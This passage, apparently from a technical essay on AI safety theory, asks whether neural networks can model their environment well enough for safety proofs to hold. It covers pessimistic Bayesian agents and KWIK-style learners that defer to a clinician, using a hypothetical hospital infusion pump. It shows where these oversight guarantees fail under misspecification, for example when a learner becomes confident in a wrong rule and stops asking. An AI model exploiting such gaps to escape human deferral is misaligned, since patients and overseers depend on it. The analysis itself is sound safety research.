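$$x^2 \approx x - \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{g_s(x)}{4^s}$$

with an error of at most $4^{-(m+1)}$. Ten stages need only a few units each and bring the error down to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. They produce a zigzag of 1,024 pieces, for which a single layer would need about a thousand units. Once a network can square, it can multiply, because $xy = \frac{1}{2}[(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2]$. Once it can multiply, it can compute polynomials.

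### How large the network must be

Cybenko's theorem gives no size, and he suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Yarotsky supplies a count for ReLU networks. He considers functions of $d$ variables whose values and derivatives up to order $n$ are all at most 1. A single architecture, with its weights adjusted to the target, can approximate every such function with a largest error of $\varepsilon$, using at most

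$$c\,\varepsilon^{-d/n}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + 1\right)$$

weights, where $c$ depends on $d$ and $n$. The proof lays a grid over the cube with about $N$ points along each side, uses a polynomial near each grid point, and blends the polynomials together. The error shrinks like $N^{-n}$, so $N$ must grow like $\varepsilon^{-1/n}$, and the grid has about $N^d$ points.

Suppose the pump's network takes 20 inputs, the target is twice differentiable, and the hospital will accept an error of 0.1. Then $\varepsilon^{-d/n} = 0.1^{-10} = 10^{10}$. A network with ten billion weights is feasible today, but that figure leaves out the bound's constant factor. Yarotsky's formula for the grid gives about 65,000 points along each side, or roughly 10⁹⁶ in all, so the constant is at least about 10⁸⁶. The exponent is more informative for the hospital than the total, because it shows that cutting the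 error tenfold multiplies the bound by about ten billion.

Part of this requirement is unavoidable. *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) halves the exponent, up to logarithms, for very deep networks of fixed width, which lowers the power of ten in the example from 10¹⁰ to 10⁵. Yarotsky proves that no architecture able to approximate all these functions can improve on the halved exponent. The full exponent returns, again up to logarithms, if the depth grows only like a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ or if the weights must change continuously as the target changes.

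Approximating a function in a stricter norm requires a larger network. A planner that compares two nearby doses needs accurate slopes as well as accurate values, because it needs to know how the outcome changes with the dose. According to *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in $W^{s,p}$ norms* (2019), controlling first derivatives changes the exponent in the bound on network size from $d/n$ to $d/(n-1)$. For the pump, this raises the power of ten in the bound from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰.

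These counts cover the worst function in a very broad class, and a real target probably has more structure. The power falls to $0.1^{-2}$, or 100, if either the right dose depends on only four combinations of the 20 readings or the target has ten bounded derivatives instead of two. The target may also be a tree of simple calculations that each take two numbers and return one. Combining 20 readings takes 19 such calculations, each needing on the order of ten weights, so the total is a few hundred before allowing for constants and for errors that build up along the tree. Physiology plausibly has structure of this kind, but nobody has measured how much.

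Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, describes another kind of structure. He writes the target as a mixture of waves and defines $C_f$ as the total strength of the waves, each multiplied by its frequency:

$$C_f = \int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

A function $f$ with a small $C_f$ doesn't oscillate much. For any probability distribution over inputs in a ball of radius $r$, some network with one hidden layer of $N$ units approximates $f$ with a mean squared error of at most $(2rC_f)^2/N$. The exponent of $N$ doesn't depend on the input dimension. The proof relies on $f$ being an average over infinitely many possible units, which a random sample of $N$ units can estimate.

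With $r = C_f = 1$ and 20 inputs, a network with 400 units and 8,801 parameters is enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. Methods that add up fixed functions and adjust only their coefficients can't achieve a mean squared error better than order $N^{-2/d}$ over the whole class, so they would need about 10²⁰ terms here. But Barron warns that $C_f$ can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If it were 2²⁰, about a million, the bound would require about 4 × 10¹⁴ units. He also gives many examples in which $C_f$ grows only like $d$ or $\sqrt{d}$. The hospital doesn't know its target's $C_f$, and ordinary smoothness alone doesn't keep it small.

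### Small errors on average, large errors at one input

Barron's bound limits only the average error, so it allows the failure that the hospital fears most. A network that predicts a probability can have a mean squared error of 0.01 and still be completely wrong on one input in a hundred, or 10,000 of the pump's million decisions. To rule out complete error on any group of inputs that makes up a millionth of the total, the mean squared error must be below 10⁻⁶. With $C_f = 1$, that takes about four million units, or 88 million parameters.

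The hospital can cover unusual patients and failing sensors without adding units, because Barron's bound holds for every distribution over the inputs. If it picks a distribution that gives this group half the probability, a network with the same 400 units but different weights can achieve a mean squared error of at most 0.02 within the group. The theorems of Cybenko and of Leshno and colleagues go further and limit the error at every input in the box.

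A low average error on routine cases doesn't show that a network is good enough, because the network may still be wrong on rare inputs. Rare inputs alone don't show that networks lack the capacity to get them right.

### Histories and transformers

The pump's network must predict from the whole history, which grows with every decision. The theorems so far concern a fixed number of inputs, but we can apply them by cutting the history to a fixed window. A one-day window with a reading every five minutes and 20 numbers per reading has 5,760 inputs. With $n = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Yarotsky's power is then $10^{2880}$ in the worst case. No network could be that large, so any claim that a real network models long histories well has to rely on structure.

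Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, build in some of that structure. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position in the input sequence a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes the result at each position separately. For sequences of a fixed length with bounded entries, transformers can approximate any continuous function if the inputs encode their positions. For example, attention can copy each of the $T$ readings into its own slot at the last position, and the small network there can be one of Cybenko's networks.

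Attention can easily represent some kinds of dependence on history. If a drug leaves the body at a steady rate, the amount still present is a sum of past doses, with older doses weighted less, and a single attention layer can approximate that sum. Attention over the whole history can also easily represent the disaster twin from the pessimistic agent's safety proof, which only involves checking whether an event has ever happened. But if attention is limited to a window, the twin predicts normal rewards again once the event has left the window, whereas the proof requires it to predict zero reward forever.

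Other histories are harder because a transformer applies the same number of layers however long the history is. Suppose five drugs run through five channels of the pump, and nurses sometimes rearrange them. To determine which drug is now in the first channel, the network has to combine all the rearrangements in order. Complexity theorists have strong reasons to believe that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for histories of every length if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the length. This belief depends on the unproven conjecture that shallow circuits which count and compare cannot do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can.

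The problem is milder for a stated horizon. The network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for a thousand rearrangements and twenty for a million, so a network with a few dozen layers could be deep enough.

Intermediate reasoning steps can also get around this limit. If the transformer writes out the current arrangement after every change and reads it back at the next one, each step requires only a small lookup. The proofs that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a program can, use the same method. They let the transformer write one intermediate step for each step of the computation, with no limit on the number of steps. They also assume unlimited numerical precision, or at least precision that grows with the length of the text. Telling a million positions apart,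 for example, takes 20 bits. A real transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision has only finitely many possible states, so it is not Turing-complete, and the hospital can't use those proofs to conclude that its class contains every computable world-model.

### Environments that contain the agent

All these theorems are about approximating a fixed target, but a network used in a hospital can change the target through its predictions. Suppose a nurse sees the predicted probability that a patient's blood pressure will collapse and intervenes whenever it is at least 0.5. The true probability is 0.05 with the intervention and 0.9 without it. A prediction below 0.5 is then too low by more than 0.4, and a prediction of 0.5 or more is too high by at least 0.45. No setting of the weights makes the prediction accurate, even in a larger network.

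The nurse's sharp threshold causes the problem. If she instead intervened with a probability equal to the prediction $p$, the true probability would be $0.9 - 0.85p$, and a prediction of about 0.49 would be correct.

A network can be too small to model its environment exactly when that environment contains other agents as complex as itself. If a hundred network-controlled pumps share one clinician, how soon she responds to one pump depends on the requests from the other 99. To predict her response time exactly, each network would have to predict the outputs of 99 networks of its own size, while each of those networks is also predicting the outputs of all the others.

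*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for idealized Bayesian agents. Each agent considers hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself and its future actions. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when other agents are learning at the same time. Game theorists call this condition on the hypotheses a grain of truth, and it is realizability applied to a world with other agents. Meulemans and colleagues call it hard to satisfy for any interesting class. They construct a class that satisfies it by using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random in cases like the nurse with the threshold.

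This shows that self-reference doesn't make realizability incoherent. But the construction doesn't help with a network of fixed size, since it also relies on a prior over all computable universes that no computer can calculate exactly. They also observe that a universe with many similar agents has a shorter description than one with many different agents, because one program describes them all. The hundred pumps run copies of one network, so a model of the ward need not be a hundred times as large, although running it may still take a hundred times as much computation.

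The imitator avoids most of these problems because it models only the clinician and, as Cohen replied in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, can be larger than the mentor it imitates. Modeling her does not become circular when she tries to guess what the pump will do next, because she makes that guess with her own brain, so a large enough model of her includes it, even when the guess is wrong. Cohen's reply fails for two networks that imitate each other, since they cannot both be larger. It also shows only that a large enough network has room for a good model, and nobody knows how large a network must be to contain a near-perfect model of a clinician.

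This reply helps the pessimistic agent less, because that agent also needs a model of the patients' responses. If those responses depend on other pumps, or on nurses who react to the network's predictions, the hospital must either model those influences or remove them, for example by hiding the predictions from the nurses.

### What the hospital can conclude

The hospital can't use the theorems to certify a particular network, because it doesn't know its target's smoothness or $C_f$. It can instead test a trained network on fresh records. If the network predicts them well, then a good setting of the weights exists for cases like those in the test. A poor result is less informative, since the class may contain a good model that training missed. If the network makes no serious errors on 50,000 independent test cases, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors is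 below 60 in a million decisions. The test works best for a clinician who nearly always does the same thing in the same situation. When outcomes are noisy, the hospital can't tell whether the remaining error comes from chance or from a missing hypothesis.

A defensible conclusion would therefore specify a domain, a horizon and a norm. For the imitator, it might be that some setting of the weights gives each of the clinician's possible actions a probability within 0.01 of the true one, for patients monitored for up to three days with all readings in the normal recording range. Three days is 864 decisions, few enough for ten rounds of pairwise combination to cover. To support the claim, the hospital would need test results for each kind of patient and medical reasons to expect a simple structure.

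The Bayesian theorems measure distance by KL divergence, which can be infinite even when every probability is within 0.01 of the truth. This happens, for example, if a model gives probability zero to an action that the clinician takes once in 200 decisions. The hospital should therefore state the claim in terms of log-probabilities. If every action always has positive probability and the log-probabilities vary continuously over the domain, the universal approximation theorems apply to them too. If a network's outputs, before it normalizes them into probabilities, are within $\varepsilon$ of the true log-probabilities, its KL divergence from the truth is at most $2\varepsilon$ at each decision.

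## How near is near enough for a Bayesian agent

Suppose the hospital has established premises 1 and 2. No hypothesis in the network class is exactly true, but one of them loses only about 0.001 nats per decision. That is roughly the loss from putting the chance of a dangerous fall in blood pressure at 1.4 percent when it is really 2 percent. Premise 3 of the capacity argument is that the theorems need only a near-correct model like this one.

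### Good average predictions, a growing total

A Bayesian agent predicts with a mixture $\xi$, which averages the probabilities from all its hypotheses, weighted by belief. For any sequence of observations $x_{1:T}$ and any hypothesis $\nu$ in the class,

$$\xi(x_{1:T}) = \sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(x_{1:T}) \;\ge\; w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:T})$$

because dropping all the terms but one can only lower the sum. Cohen and Hutter use this inequality for the true model, but it holds for a wrong one too. Taking logarithms and averaging over what the true environment $\mu$ produces gives

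$$D_T(\mu \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)} + D_T(\mu \,\|\, \nu)$$

where $D_T$ is the KL divergence over all $T$ steps together. The first term is a one-off price for not knowing in advance which hypothesis to use. The second is the accumulated error of the hypothesis itself.

If $\nu$ is the truth, the second term is zero. With a prior weight of $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion, the agent's expected total loss is at most 20 nats, however long it runs. Each step at which the mixture misjudges the probability of some event by 0.1 or more has an expected loss of at least 0.02 nats, so the expected number of such steps is at most 1,000.

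If $\nu$ loses 0.001 nats per step, the bound for a million steps is 20 + 1,000 nats. The average is only 0.00102 nats per step, so most predictions remain good. But the bound allows 51,000 steps with errors of 0.1 or more, and another 50,000 in each additional million. The deferral proofs need this total to stay finite however many steps are taken, for example to show that the imitator's questions become rare.

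### What the posterior settles on

More data do not remove this error. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses. The set can contain more than one hypothesis, and their posterior weights may never converge. For independent observations, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved that the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, provided that the prior puts enough weight close to that hypothesis and the class is not too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition on prior weight is not enough by itself.

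If two wrong models start with equal prior weights and lose 0.0010 and 0.0011 nats per step, the better one leads by 10 nats on average after 100,000 steps, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. If both models make small, unrelated errors at every step, the lead at that point typically varies by about 20 nats, so the worse model is ahead about three times in ten. There is a 90 percent chance that one model or the other holds more than 95 percent of the weight. After a million steps, the average lead is 100 nats, and the better model is almost always ahead.

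This is a problem for an agent that asks for help when its plausible models disagree. With $\alpha$ = 10⁻⁸, the worse model leaves the top set once it is about 18 nats behind, which takes about 184,000 observations on average. The agent then stops asking because only one model remains, although that model is still wrong by 0.0010 nats per decision.

### Where the pessimism proof breaks

The safety proof for the pessimistic agent relies on the reciprocal of the true model's weight never rising on average. For a wrong model $\nu$, the same calculation gives

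$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{1}{w(\nu \mid h, x)}\right] = \frac{1}{w(\nu \mid h)} \sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{\xi(x)}{\nu(x)}$$

When $\nu = \mu$, the sum is at most one, but otherwise it can be larger. Suppose the true chance of a dangerous fall is 2 percent, while $\nu$ puts it at 1 percent and the mixture at 1.5 percent. The sum is then about 1.005, so the reciprocal rises by half a percent on average at that decision. Cohen and Hutter's comparison with a share price no longer applies, because it requires a price that does not rise on average. The proof therefore no longer gives a lower limit on the model's weight, or the lower limit on the disaster twin's weight that depends on it.

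Part of the safety result can be proved another way, without assuming that any model is true. Suppose the prior gives every model its own twin, which has at least a fraction $c$ of that model's weight and makes the same predictions until the event $E$ happens. Until then, the twins together hold at least $c$ of the posterior. If $1-\beta$ is less than $c$, the top set must include at least one twin, which is enough to stop the agent from causing $E$ by its own choice.

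A prior over programs that halves the weight for each extra bit meets this condition, but a class of fixed-size networks may not. Accuracy matters again when the hospital defines $E$, because a program that detects "a dose that will kill this patient" must contain a good model of the patient. Without a true model, there is also no guarantee that the agent will ask less over time.

### Rare disasters barely affect KL divergence

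Suppose each decision has a true risk of 10⁻⁶ of killing the patient, and a model puts the risk at 10⁻¹⁰. The divergence per decision is

$$10^{-6}\ln\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-10}} + (1-10^{-6})\ln\frac{1-10^{-6}}{1-10^{-10}} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{-6} \text{ nats}$$

This is less than a hundredth of the 0.001 nats that seemed acceptable. Over a million decisions, the model's predicted chance of at least one death is 0.01 percent, but the true chance is 63 percent.

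A million decisions pass without a death 37 percent of the time, and that safety record favours the wrong model over the truth by a factor of about 2.7. A single death in a million decisions, which is the outcome the hospital wanted to prevent, would instead favour the truth by about 3,700 to 1.

A pessimistic agent could tolerate a factor of 2.7 if the truth were in its class with a reasonable weight. The danger is greater when, within the class, better accuracy on routine predictions comes with worse accuracy about disasters. Suppose model A loses 0.0010 nats per decision on routine predictions and underestimates the risk of death as above, while model B loses 0.0011 nats on routine predictions but has the right risk of death. Model A is nearer to the truth in KL divergence. After a million decisions without a death, its log-likelihood would be about 101 nats higher than B's on average.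 Each death would reduce that difference by about 9.2 nats, so eliminating it would take eleven deaths.

The imitator can also make errors that barely raise the KL divergence. Suppose the clinician never gives a certain overdose, but every policy in the imitator's top set gives it a probability of 10⁻⁶. This adds about one nat of divergence over a million decisions. If the imitator makes nearly all of those decisions itself, it has about a 63 percent chance of giving the overdose at least once. Most networks compute probabilities with a function called softmax, which never produces an exact zero, so the hospital would have to block such actions separately.

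### Closeness that would be enough

A small enough KL divergence over the whole lifetime does limit rare events. If an event has a true probability $p$ and the model gives it $q$, the total divergence must be at least

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to at least one death, the true probability is below 1 percent as long as the total divergence is below 0.036 nats. Over a million decisions, that limit averages 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats per decision.

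A bound on probability ratios is more useful for repairing the proof. Suppose that after every history and action, the true probability of each outcome is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the model's. Then any event within $T$ decisions is at most $e^{\varepsilon T}$ times as likely as the model predicts. In a world where $\nu$ was true, the reciprocal argument would work exactly as before. So in the real world,

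$$P\left[\,w(\nu \mid h) \text{ falls to } w(\nu)/c \text{ or below within } T \text{ steps}\,\right] \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon T}}{c}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 10⁻⁶ and a million decisions, the failure bound grows only by a factor of 2.7.

We can relax this requirement because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose every log-probability is within 0.001 of the truth, so every probability is within about 0.1 percent of its true value. Then, with 99 percent probability, the logarithm of the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities of the whole history is below about 3.5. The bound on the probability of failure becomes 1 percent plus about $34/c$, and the hospital can compensate for the factor of 34 with a smaller $\alpha$ or a larger $\beta$. The required accuracy grows with the square root of the lifetime, so a hundred times as many decisions would require ten times the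 accuracy.

For very rare outcomes, this is stricter than necessary. If an event happens once in a million decisions and the model gives it half its true probability, the event doubles the ratio only once in those million decisions. The hospital could therefore accept an estimate of the risk of death that was wrong by a factor of two. Estimating the risk even that accurately from records would take around ten million decisions, which would include about ten deaths.

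Ratio bounds also have to hold in every situation the pump meets. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) similarly points out that existing guarantees for learners with slightly wrong models typically require the model to be close to the environment in all states, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions.

### When the posterior misses the nearest model

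*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a simple problem in which the posterior does not even converge to the nearest model. Each data point starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, the input $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and the output $y$ is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The learner chooses among polynomials of different degrees and assumes the noise is equally strong at every $x$.

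The nearest hypothesis in KL divergence is a flat line at zero, which is also the true average of $y$. It belongs to the simplest model, which has substantial prior weight. Yet in the main experiments, which use independent inputs instead of powers of $x$, the posterior moves to increasingly complex models as the data grow, and these models predict badly. The points that lie exactly on the line cause this failure, and standard Bayesian inference does well without them.

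A mixture of polynomials from this class can predict little noise at $x = 0$ and a lot elsewhere if its curves agree at zero and spread out on either side, but no single polynomial in the class can do this. Such a mixture gets a better log-likelihood than the nearest single hypothesis, so Bayes' rule favors it even though its individual curves estimate the average poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The mixture inequality still holds, because it concerns only log-likelihood. A pump's records might have a similar structure if half of them came from stable patients whose readings hardly change.

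Their evidence is experimental, and they say further study is needed to learn whether the same happens with real data. In a related test with a single large model, the posterior eventually recovered, but it took far more data than a correct model would need.

As a remedy, they raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

$$w_\eta(\nu \mid x_{1:n}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n})^{\eta}$$

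The result is a tempered posterior, which equals the ordinary posterior when $\eta = 1$ and the prior when $\eta = 0$. Their SafeBayes algorithm tries several values of $\eta$. For each one, it goes through the data in order and records the expected log-loss on the next observation of a hypothesis drawn from the current tempered posterior. It then keeps the $\eta$ with the lowest total loss.

SafeBayes scores individual hypotheses because scoring the mixture would reward hypercompression and favour an $\eta$ close to one. In the polynomial example, it selected an $\eta$ of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the experiments, SafeBayes did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

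Tempering can also help with the broken step in the pessimism proof. If the truth is in the class, its tempered weight obeys the same lower limit as before. If it is not, and the observations are independent, a small enough $\eta$ can stop the reciprocal of the nearest model's weight from rising on average. A rival $\nu'$ causes no rise if

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\left(\frac{\nu'(x)}{\nu(x)}\right)^{\eta}\right] \le 1$$

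For the two models that lose 0.0010 and 0.0011 nats, with small and unrelated errors, this requires an $\eta$ of about 0.05. After 100,000 observations, the average odds are then about 1.6 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. The agent keeps substantial weight on both models for much longer, but it also learns twenty times more slowly.

Tempering still protects only the nearest model. Of models A and B, the nearer is the one that underestimates deaths. To be protected, a model must also be the nearest after every history, and a pump's observations are not independent. If A is nearer for routine patients and B for unusual ones, neither is always the nearest.

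### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel helped develop, replaces each single distribution with a closed, convex set of distributions, which Kosoy calls a credal set. For example, one hypothesis might be that giving a drug at a certain rate causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure between 1 and 2 percent of the time. The hypothesis is true as long as the risk stays in that range, even if the risk varies from patient to patient in ways the agent cannot model.

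The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. In a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome, the value of action $a$ under hypothesis $h$ is

$$v_h(a) = \min_{P \in h(a)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(a, y)]$$

Suppose the reward is 0 if there is a dangerous fall and 1 otherwise. The agent values each rate by its expected reward at the highest risk in its range, so a rate with a risk between 1 and 2 percent is worth 0.98, and a rate with a risk between 0.5 and 4 percent is worth 0.96. The agent prefers the first rate, although the second might be safer.

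The guarantee concerns regret. If $h^*$ is a true hypothesis, regret is the shortfall from the best worst-case value under $h^*$:

$$R_T = T\max_a v_{h^*}(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, y_t)\right]$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average reward eventually reaches at least the level that $h^*$ guarantees. Nature may choose a different distribution from the set at every step, even in response to the agent's earlier behaviour. When several hypotheses are true at once, the agent does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees, as Appel and Kosoy point out.

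The class must still contain a true hypothesis, but this is now much easier to arrange. For instance, a hypothesis could include every distribution whose probabilities are within a certain ratio of a network's prediction. However, the resulting guarantee is weaker. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true but guarantees nothing, so the hospital would need sets wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to distinguish between doses.

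Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, for two kinds of problem. In one of them, the agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ possible states and $A$ actions. After $T$ episodes, its regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

With 100 patient states and ten drug rates, this bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about ten million episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

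Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case with an efficient algorithm. In this case, actions and outcomes are points in balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. Their learner runs in polynomial time with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, again ignoring logarithms. They also show that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient algorithm.

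An agent with these guarantees still needs a mentor. For a million decisions, $\sqrt{T}$ is a thousand, so if each death reduces the reward by one unit, regret of that order could include a thousand deaths. The agent also explores. In a simpler version of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm, it starts with a small set of outcomes it considers possible and enlarges the set as it observes more. If the set contains no outcome for some action, the agent tries that action to find out what happens. This is reasonable in a bandit problem, where every round offers the same choices, but trying an unknown action on a patient could be fatal. Neither paper's setting includes a mentor who could act instead.

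In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. They tested it on a two-armed bandit whose arms give a reward 30 and 70 percent of the time. In risky worlds, the 70 percent arm sometimes loses 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, and instead plans for the worst case.

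| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret equaled the regret from pulling the lower-reward arm 99 times. In mostly risky worlds, it did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior. The Bayesian that did badly had a poor prior, but that prior still gave risky worlds a weight of 1 percent, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the truth is missing from the hypothesis class. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, with $\beta$ above 0.99, would also have planned for the risky worlds at first.

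Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems in which the state doesn't change and the set of hypotheses is small, and its regret still grows linearly with time. They list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation as open problems, and the pump's network would need all three.

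## Deferral guarantees that tolerate a wrong model class

When the model class is slightly wrong, the Bayesian proofs fail because nothing guarantees that the posterior keeps weight on the hypothesis nearest the truth. Other learners that ask for help don't use a prior, so their theorems might tolerate a wrong class better.

### Learners that know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a learning model called KWIK, after the paper's title. The learner has a class of functions $H$. An adversary picks the true function $h^*$ from the class, and then chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input $x$, the learner either predicts $h^*(x)$ or says "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output, perhaps with some noise. A KWIK learner must meet two conditions:

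- with probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth;
- it says "I don't know" at most $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$ times, however long the run.

This is a deferral guarantee if every "I don't know" goes to the clinician. It holds for any sequence of inputs, including one where the network's doses affect its later inputs.

The simplest KWIK learner works with a finite class $H$ and noise-free outputs. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that agree with every output observed so far. If they all give the same output for a new input, the learner predicts that output. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct output, and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so there are at most $|H|-1$ of them. The true hypothesis always stays on the list, so the learner is right whenever the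 list agrees.

Avoiding every mistake can require many questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a rule that says "yes" only when certain variables, out of $n$ yes-or-no variables, are all true. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure can find the rule with $n+1$ mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ questions. With 40 variables, that is 41 mistakes against about a million questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners that may make some mistakes and ask some questions, but the hospital can't accept even a few mistakes if one of them could be fatal.

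Noise increases the number of questions a learner may need to ask. To estimate the probability of a single event to within 0.01, with 99 percent confidence, Li and colleagues' bound allows about 26,500 questions. For linear functions of $d$ variables with noisy outputs, the bound is of order $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithms. Walsh and Szita (2012), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, improved on the earlier bounds and used KWIK regression to learn parts of structured environment models. Deep networks are much more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors, and according to *reliable prediction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, KWIK-learnability is hard to prove for classes more complicated than those.

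### How one small error misleads the learner

Suppose the clinician stops the drug whenever the patient's blood pressure, rounded to a whole number, is below 64. The learner considers four rules, which stop the drug below 60, 65, 70 or 75. The best of these, "below 65", differs from the clinician's rule only at a reading of 64, where it stops the drug unnecessarily.

If the first reading is 64, the rule "below 60" continues the drug and the other three stop it. The learner asks the clinician, who continues the drug. The learner then deletes the other three rules, including the best one. With only "below 60" left, no rules can disagree, so the learner never asks again. From then on, it continues the drug at readings of 60 to 63, where the clinician would have stopped it.

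The same learner does well when the patients arrive in a different order. If the first two readings are 62 and 67, the clinician's first answer deletes "below 60" and the second deletes "below 70" and "below 75". The best rule remains, and its only error is harmless.

The learner can also run out of hypotheses. If the clinician halves the rate at 64, which none of the four rules ever does, the learner deletes all four. As Li and colleagues point out, an empty list proves that the truth was not in the class. This is the safest way to fail, because the hospital finds out and can give control back to the clinician.

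The KWIK definition does not protect against the dangerous case, in which the truth is outside the class and the learner becomes confident in a wrong rule. The definition still limits the number of questions the learner can ask in that case, but it no longer requires the learner's predictions to be accurate.

### Allowing for error in the class

A small change to the learner prevents this. Suppose the hospital knows that the best hypothesis is never wrong by more than $D$. The learner now deletes a hypothesis only if its prediction differs from an observed answer by more than $D$, and asks only if the remaining predictions span more than $2D$. Otherwise it predicts the midpoint of their range.

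The learner never removes the best hypothesis. When the learner asks, the highest and lowest predictions are more than $2D$ apart, so they can't both be within $D$ of the answer, and the learner removes at least one hypothesis. The limit of $|H|-1$ questions therefore still holds. When the learner predicts, the midpoint is within $D$ of the best hypothesis and so within $2D$ of the truth.

For example, suppose four models predict that a dose will lower a patient's blood pressure by 4, 7, 10 or 20 points, and $D$ is 2. The predictions span 16 points, so the learner queries the true fall, which is 8 points. It then keeps the models that predicted 7 and 10. If those two predict falls of 12 and 15 points for the next patient, the learner predicts 13.5, which is at most 4 points off.

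The hospital would have to know $D$, and $D$ would have to hold for every input, including the rarest. If the hospital sets $D$ too low, the learner may again delete the best model. If the learner predicts probabilities and $D$ is 0.01, the guarantee allows it to miss a 2 percent risk of death entirely. The repair also doesn't help with the four stopping rules, because a rule that gives the wrong yes-or-no answer is off by the full distance between yes and no.

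In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the KWIK definition to allow nonzero approximation error. They showed that an efficient model learner in this weaker sense still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. But they found that learning can become substantially slower, even for simple problems.

Linear functions illustrate how this can happen. Suppose the network's last layer has $d$ units and its output is a linear function of them. If the truth is exactly linear and there is no noise, a KWIK learner needs at most $d$ questions, because every further input is a combination of the ones it has seen. Now suppose that the truth is only within $D$ of a linear function. In $d$ dimensions there are at least $e^{d\gamma^2/4}$ unit vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other, meaning that no two have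 an inner product larger than $\gamma$ in size. Take these as the inputs, and suppose that the true output is zero at all of them except possibly one, $a$, where it is $D/\gamma$ or $-D/\gamma$. The linear function

$$f(x) = \frac{D}{\gamma}\, a \cdot x$$

is exactly right at $a$ when the output there is $D/\gamma$, and it is within $D$ of zero at all the others. Its negative does the same for $-D/\gamma$.

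Even after seeing zeros at every earlier input, then, the learner can't rule out a nonzero value at the next one, so it has to ask every time to keep its errors below $D/\gamma$. With $d$ = 1,000, $\gamma$ = ¼ and $D$ = 0.01, there are about six million such inputs. A learner that must keep its errors below 0.04 could therefore have to ask at every one of the pump's million decisions. If the truth had been exactly linear, 1,000 questions would have been enough.

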